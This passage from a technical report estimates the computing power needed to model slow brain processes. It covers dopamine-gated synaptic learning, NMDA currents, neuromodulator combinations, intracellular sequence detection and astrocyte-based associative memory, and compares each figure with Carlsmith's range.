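3. If the two spikes were within a few tens of milliseconds of each other, the model changes the synapse's trace. It usually raises the trace if the arriving spike came first and lowers it if the receiving neuron fired first.
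4. The trace fades over a few seconds.
5. While dopamine is present, the synapse's strength changes in proportion to the dopamine level multiplied by the trace.

Dopamine may arrive seconds after the spikes, but the trace depends on the order of spikes that are milliseconds apart. The synapse's strength may therefore change rarely even though its trace needs frequent updates.

The slow step alone needs relatively little computation. If dopamine arrived once every 10 seconds and changing a synapse's strength took two FLOPs, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But the model also has to maintain the traces. Each time a spike arrives at a synapse, the model uses about two FLOPs to apply the fading since the last update and two to add the new contribution. It has to do the same for all of the receiving neuron's synapses each time that neuron fires. Since the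 receiving neuron fires about as often, on average, as the neurons that send it spikes, the total is about eight FLOPs for every spike through a synapse.

The program can also delay changing the strengths until these same moments. If many synapses share one dopamine level, the program can keep a single running total of dopamine for all of them and use it at each synapse's next update to calculate the whole change since its previous update. This takes about four more FLOPs per update, which brings the total to 16 per spike. Across the brain, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 8 to 80 times the figure for the slow step alone.

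Sixteen FLOPs is still well within the 100 per spike that Carlsmith allows for learning. His figure for simpler rules, which only compare the activity of the two neurons, is three to five FLOPs per update. The computation needed would rise if each synapse had its own dopamine level, because the program couldn't use a shared total. Updating every synapse's strength separately 10 times per second, at four FLOPs each, would take 4 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Fading every trace once per millisecond would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

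Real synapses may use a more complicated rule. Marblestone suggests a synapse could have dozens of internal states. But he would find it "very strange" if a model needed thousands of FLOPs per spike, partly because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike.

### A slower receptor and a larger network

Slow processes can also make a cell harder to imitate by making its response depend on inputs from further back in time. The NMDA receptor, a channel found at many ordinary synapses, stays open much longer than the fastest receptors, and the current it passes depends on the neuron's voltage. Inputs that arrive at different times can therefore affect each other.

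Adding a slower process, NMDA currents, to a detailed model of a cortical neuron greatly increased the computation needed to predict its output. Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to make this prediction, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019) records that the network had to grow to seven layers when they added the currents. Carlsmith estimates that this seven-layer network uses about 10⁷ FLOPs to simulate one millisecond. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, 10,000 times the top of his range.

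There are good reasons not to apply this figure to the brain. Marblestone asked how thoroughly the researchers had searched for a smaller network. The researchers also required the network to reproduce the neuron's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond, which may be more accuracy than any task needs. Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford University, is confident that models can reproduce the useful effects of such currents more efficiently, and would be extremely surprised if a working model of human intelligence contained much biophysical detail.

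But Druckmann also thinks the tests may be too easy. They often use random inputs, whereas in living brains neighbouring synapses tend to be active together, which can produce more complicated responses. He says claims about how far a neuron can be simplified are mostly personal opinion.

Replacing a detailed mechanism with a general mathematical function can also reduce the computation. *Volterra representation enables modeling of complex synaptic nonlinear dynamics in large-scale simulations* describes a function that imitates a synapse's response without simulating its chemical reactions. With this function, a simulation of a neuron with 1,000 synapses took about 400 time steps instead of 40,000 and ran about 50 times faster. A more suitable imitation of a neuron might take far less computation than the seven-layer network.

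### Chemicals that act in combination

Marblestone couldn't rule out that slow processes such as neuropeptide signaling have so many possible states and interactions that they need a lot of computation. If each of 100 chemicals could only be high or low, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. However, a model only has to calculate what happens in the combination that is present. The number of operations depends on how many chemicals have to act together to produce each effect.

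In the earlier example, 100 chemicals that interacted in pairs needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at one update per second. The same chemicals have 161,700 possible groups of three, which would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at three FLOPs per group. Groups of four would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If neurons really responded differently to every group, computing even one update per second would exceed Carlsmith's range.

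Biology probably rules out most of these interactions. A neuron can't respond directly to a chemical for which it has no receptor, and if it has receptors for ten chemicals, they form only 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Modeling all these combinations in one neuron would take about 450 FLOPs per update, or 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s across the brain.

Different receptors also often act through the same few molecules inside the cell. In glia, for example, a wide variety of receptors either trigger calcium signals or raise or lower the level of a messenger called cyclic AMP (De Pittà and Berry 2019, *A Neuron-Glial Perspective for Computational Neuroscience*). If 100 chemicals affected a neuron only through three internal messengers, a model could add up the chemicals' contributions to each messenger and then use only the three totals. At one update per second, this would take about 600 FLOP/s per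 neuron and 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain.

That saving is smaller if separate parts of the cell respond differently. De Pittà and Berry suggest that glia may use several such signaling systems at once, and that different parts of an astrocyte may produce calcium signals in different ways. If each neuron had 100 parts that each needed a separate total, the figure would rise to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### A million chemical computations per neuron

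Bhalla's 2014 estimate of a million chemical "computations per second" in each neuron gives 10¹⁷ per second for the whole brain. To turn this into an estimate of computing power, a modeler needs two more numbers:

FLOP/s = 10¹⁷ × fraction that affects task performance × FLOPs to reproduce each one

Nobody has measured what fraction of the computations matter or how many FLOPs it takes to reproduce each one. If 1% matter and each takes one FLOP, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and if 10% matter and each takes 100 FLOPs, it is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

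Many reactions in a neuron keep it alive, for example by supplying energy or replacing worn-out proteins. A model can leave these out if it assumes they work. It is harder to leave out reactions that help determine whether a synapse changes or how readily the neuron fires. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that an adequate account of neural computation must include this kind of biochemical and genetic processing. In a talk abstract, Bhalla likewise proposes that some computations usually credited to networks take place inside single cells. Neither claim establishes how many FLOPs a model would need.

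In Bhalla's 2017 simulations, five synapses along about 10 micrometres of dendrite receive inputs one after another over several seconds. Each input starts a chemical reaction that spreads to neighbouring synapses. If the inputs arrive in order along the dendrite, the reactions reinforce each other and produce a stronger signal than the same inputs in a scrambled order. Bhalla suggests that a twofold difference should be common and a fivefold difference may be achievable.

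A large neuron with 10,000 micrometres of dendrite could have about 5,000 overlapping stretches of this kind. If a sequence takes 10 seconds, the neuron can check 500 sequences per second, and a faster, calcium-based mechanism might allow ten times as many. Bhalla also calculates that one neuron might recognise about 85 million different sequences, but distinguishes this number from the amount of computation. Each stretch can respond to many different sets of inputs without checking each set separately.

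The computation needed to include this ability depends mostly on how the model represents it. Both of these estimates cover 10¹¹ neurons:

- Keeping a score: 500 sequences per second × 20 FLOPs per sequence × 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Simulating the chemistry: 10,000 sections × 1,000 steps per second × 20 FLOPs per step × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The score would rise whenever the next input in a sequence arrived at the right time. The chemical simulation, like Bhalla's, uses sections one micrometre long and steps of one millisecond. If it tracks two molecules at 10 FLOPs each, it needs 20,000 times as much computation as the score to model the same slow process. Even the score needs as much computation as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain, although most neurons are much smaller than the one in Bhalla's estimate.

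It isn't clear that brains use this ability. The relevant inputs would have to connect next to each other in the right order, and Bhalla doesn't estimate how many of the possible sequences occur at any moment. In the simulations, the chemical signal could change a neuron's firing, but in some cases only when it greatly altered the neuron's channels. Bhalla calls these calculations proof of principle and proposes testing the idea in slices of brain tissue by activating neighbouring synapses in different orders.

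### Memories inside astrocytes

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) proposes that astrocytes could hold memories. Its model extends the Hopfield network, a standard model of memory in which each memory is a pattern of activity across N neurons. When the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, its activity changes until it matches the stored one. An ordinary Hopfield network stores memories in the connections between pairs of neurons, and the number of memories it can hold grows in proportion to N.

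In the new model, a fine branch of one astrocyte, called a process, wraps around each of the N² synapses. Activity at the synapse changes the calcium level in the process, which in turn changes the strength of the synapse. Calcium or another molecule also travels between processes, so distant synapses can affect each other. The calcium level p in the process at synapse ij follows this equation:

τ × (rate of change of p_ij) = −γ × p_ij + Σ T_ijkl × ψ(p_kl) + g(s_ij)

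Here τ sets how slowly the process responds, and γ sets how fast its calcium drains away. The last term is the influence of the synapse's own state, s. The sum is the total influence of all the other processes, where ψ converts a calcium level into a signal and T gives the strength of each link. The model stores each memory pattern in T by adding the product of the pattern's values at neurons i, j, k and l to T_ijkl.

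Each entry in T involves four neurons, so the astrocyte effectively links neurons in groups of four instead of pairs. The number of memories can then grow as N³. The neurons, synapses and astrocyte processes together number roughly N², so the number of memories per unit grows with the size of the network. In an earlier design by Krotov and Hopfield, which used extra neurons instead of an astrocyte, this ratio stayed constant.

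This comparison leaves out the links between processes, which are the N⁴ entries of T. N³ memories of N bits each contain N⁴ bits in total, so the astrocyte needs about one adjustable link per bit, as an ordinary Hopfield network does. Kozachkov and colleagues find that, in general, storing K memories requires about K/N links per process.

The following estimates apply that rule to the whole brain and assume 4 × 10¹⁰ astrocytes, each serving a group of 100 neurons with 10,000 synapses. Each link takes two FLOPs per update and one byte of storage, and the model updates it once per second.

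| Links per process | Memories per astrocyte | FLOP/s | Storage in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 100 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | About 10,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | About 1,000,000 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

If every process were linked to every other, the total would be 80 times the top of Carlsmith's range, even at one update per second. About 80,000 V100 chips could do the arithmetic, but storing the links would take about 130 million of them. Larger astrocytes would need even more links. De Pittà and Berry put the number of synapses per human astrocyte at about 300,000 to two million. With a million synapses, a single fully linked astrocyte would need 10¹² links.

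A program could store the patterns instead of the links. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) explains that Krotov and Hopfield's design produces the same kind of memory using only connections between pairs of units. But comparing the current activity with every stored pattern takes about 4 × N × K FLOPs, roughly twice as many as using the links. An index that finds likely matches could avoid most of the comparisons, but the program would still have to store the patterns.

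The cell's shape is the strongest reason to expect a lower total. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the branching structure of dendrites rules out cases where any synapse can communicate with any other and the computation could therefore grow with the square of the number of synapses. The fully linked astrocyte is such a case. A tree with 10,000 tips has fewer than 20,000 segments. If an astrocyte could adjust only how easily calcium flows through each segment, it would have fewer than 20,000 adjustable numbers instead of 100 million. Real astrocytes could have more if they used several molecules or if their branches formed loops.

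The astrocyte's response speed may also limit what such memories could do, because it affects how long they take to recall, though the memories themselves don't depend on it. De Pittà and Berry report that brief calcium events inside the astrocyte's processes last roughly 0.3 to 0.9 seconds, while those that spread along whole processes or through the cell last more than five seconds. If recall relied on signals crossing the cell, it would probably be too slow for recognising a face or following a conversation.

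So far, Kozachkov and colleagues have tested the idea only in simulations. One network stored and recovered 25 small images. This shows that the storage rule works, but 25 images are far too few to test how capacity grows. They trained another network to fill in pictures with about 40% of the pixels hidden. They also show that the astrocyte can be useful without detailed links. If every entry in T is 1, the network's output approximates self-attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. A model would then need only one calcium total per astrocyte, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain.

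Kozachkov and colleagues propose testing the theory by blocking the movement of calcium within astrocytes. If the theory is right, this should significantly impair recall, which would show that astrocytes are important for memory. To find out how much computation astrocytes need, researchers would also have to measure how many other branches each astrocyte branch can influence separately.
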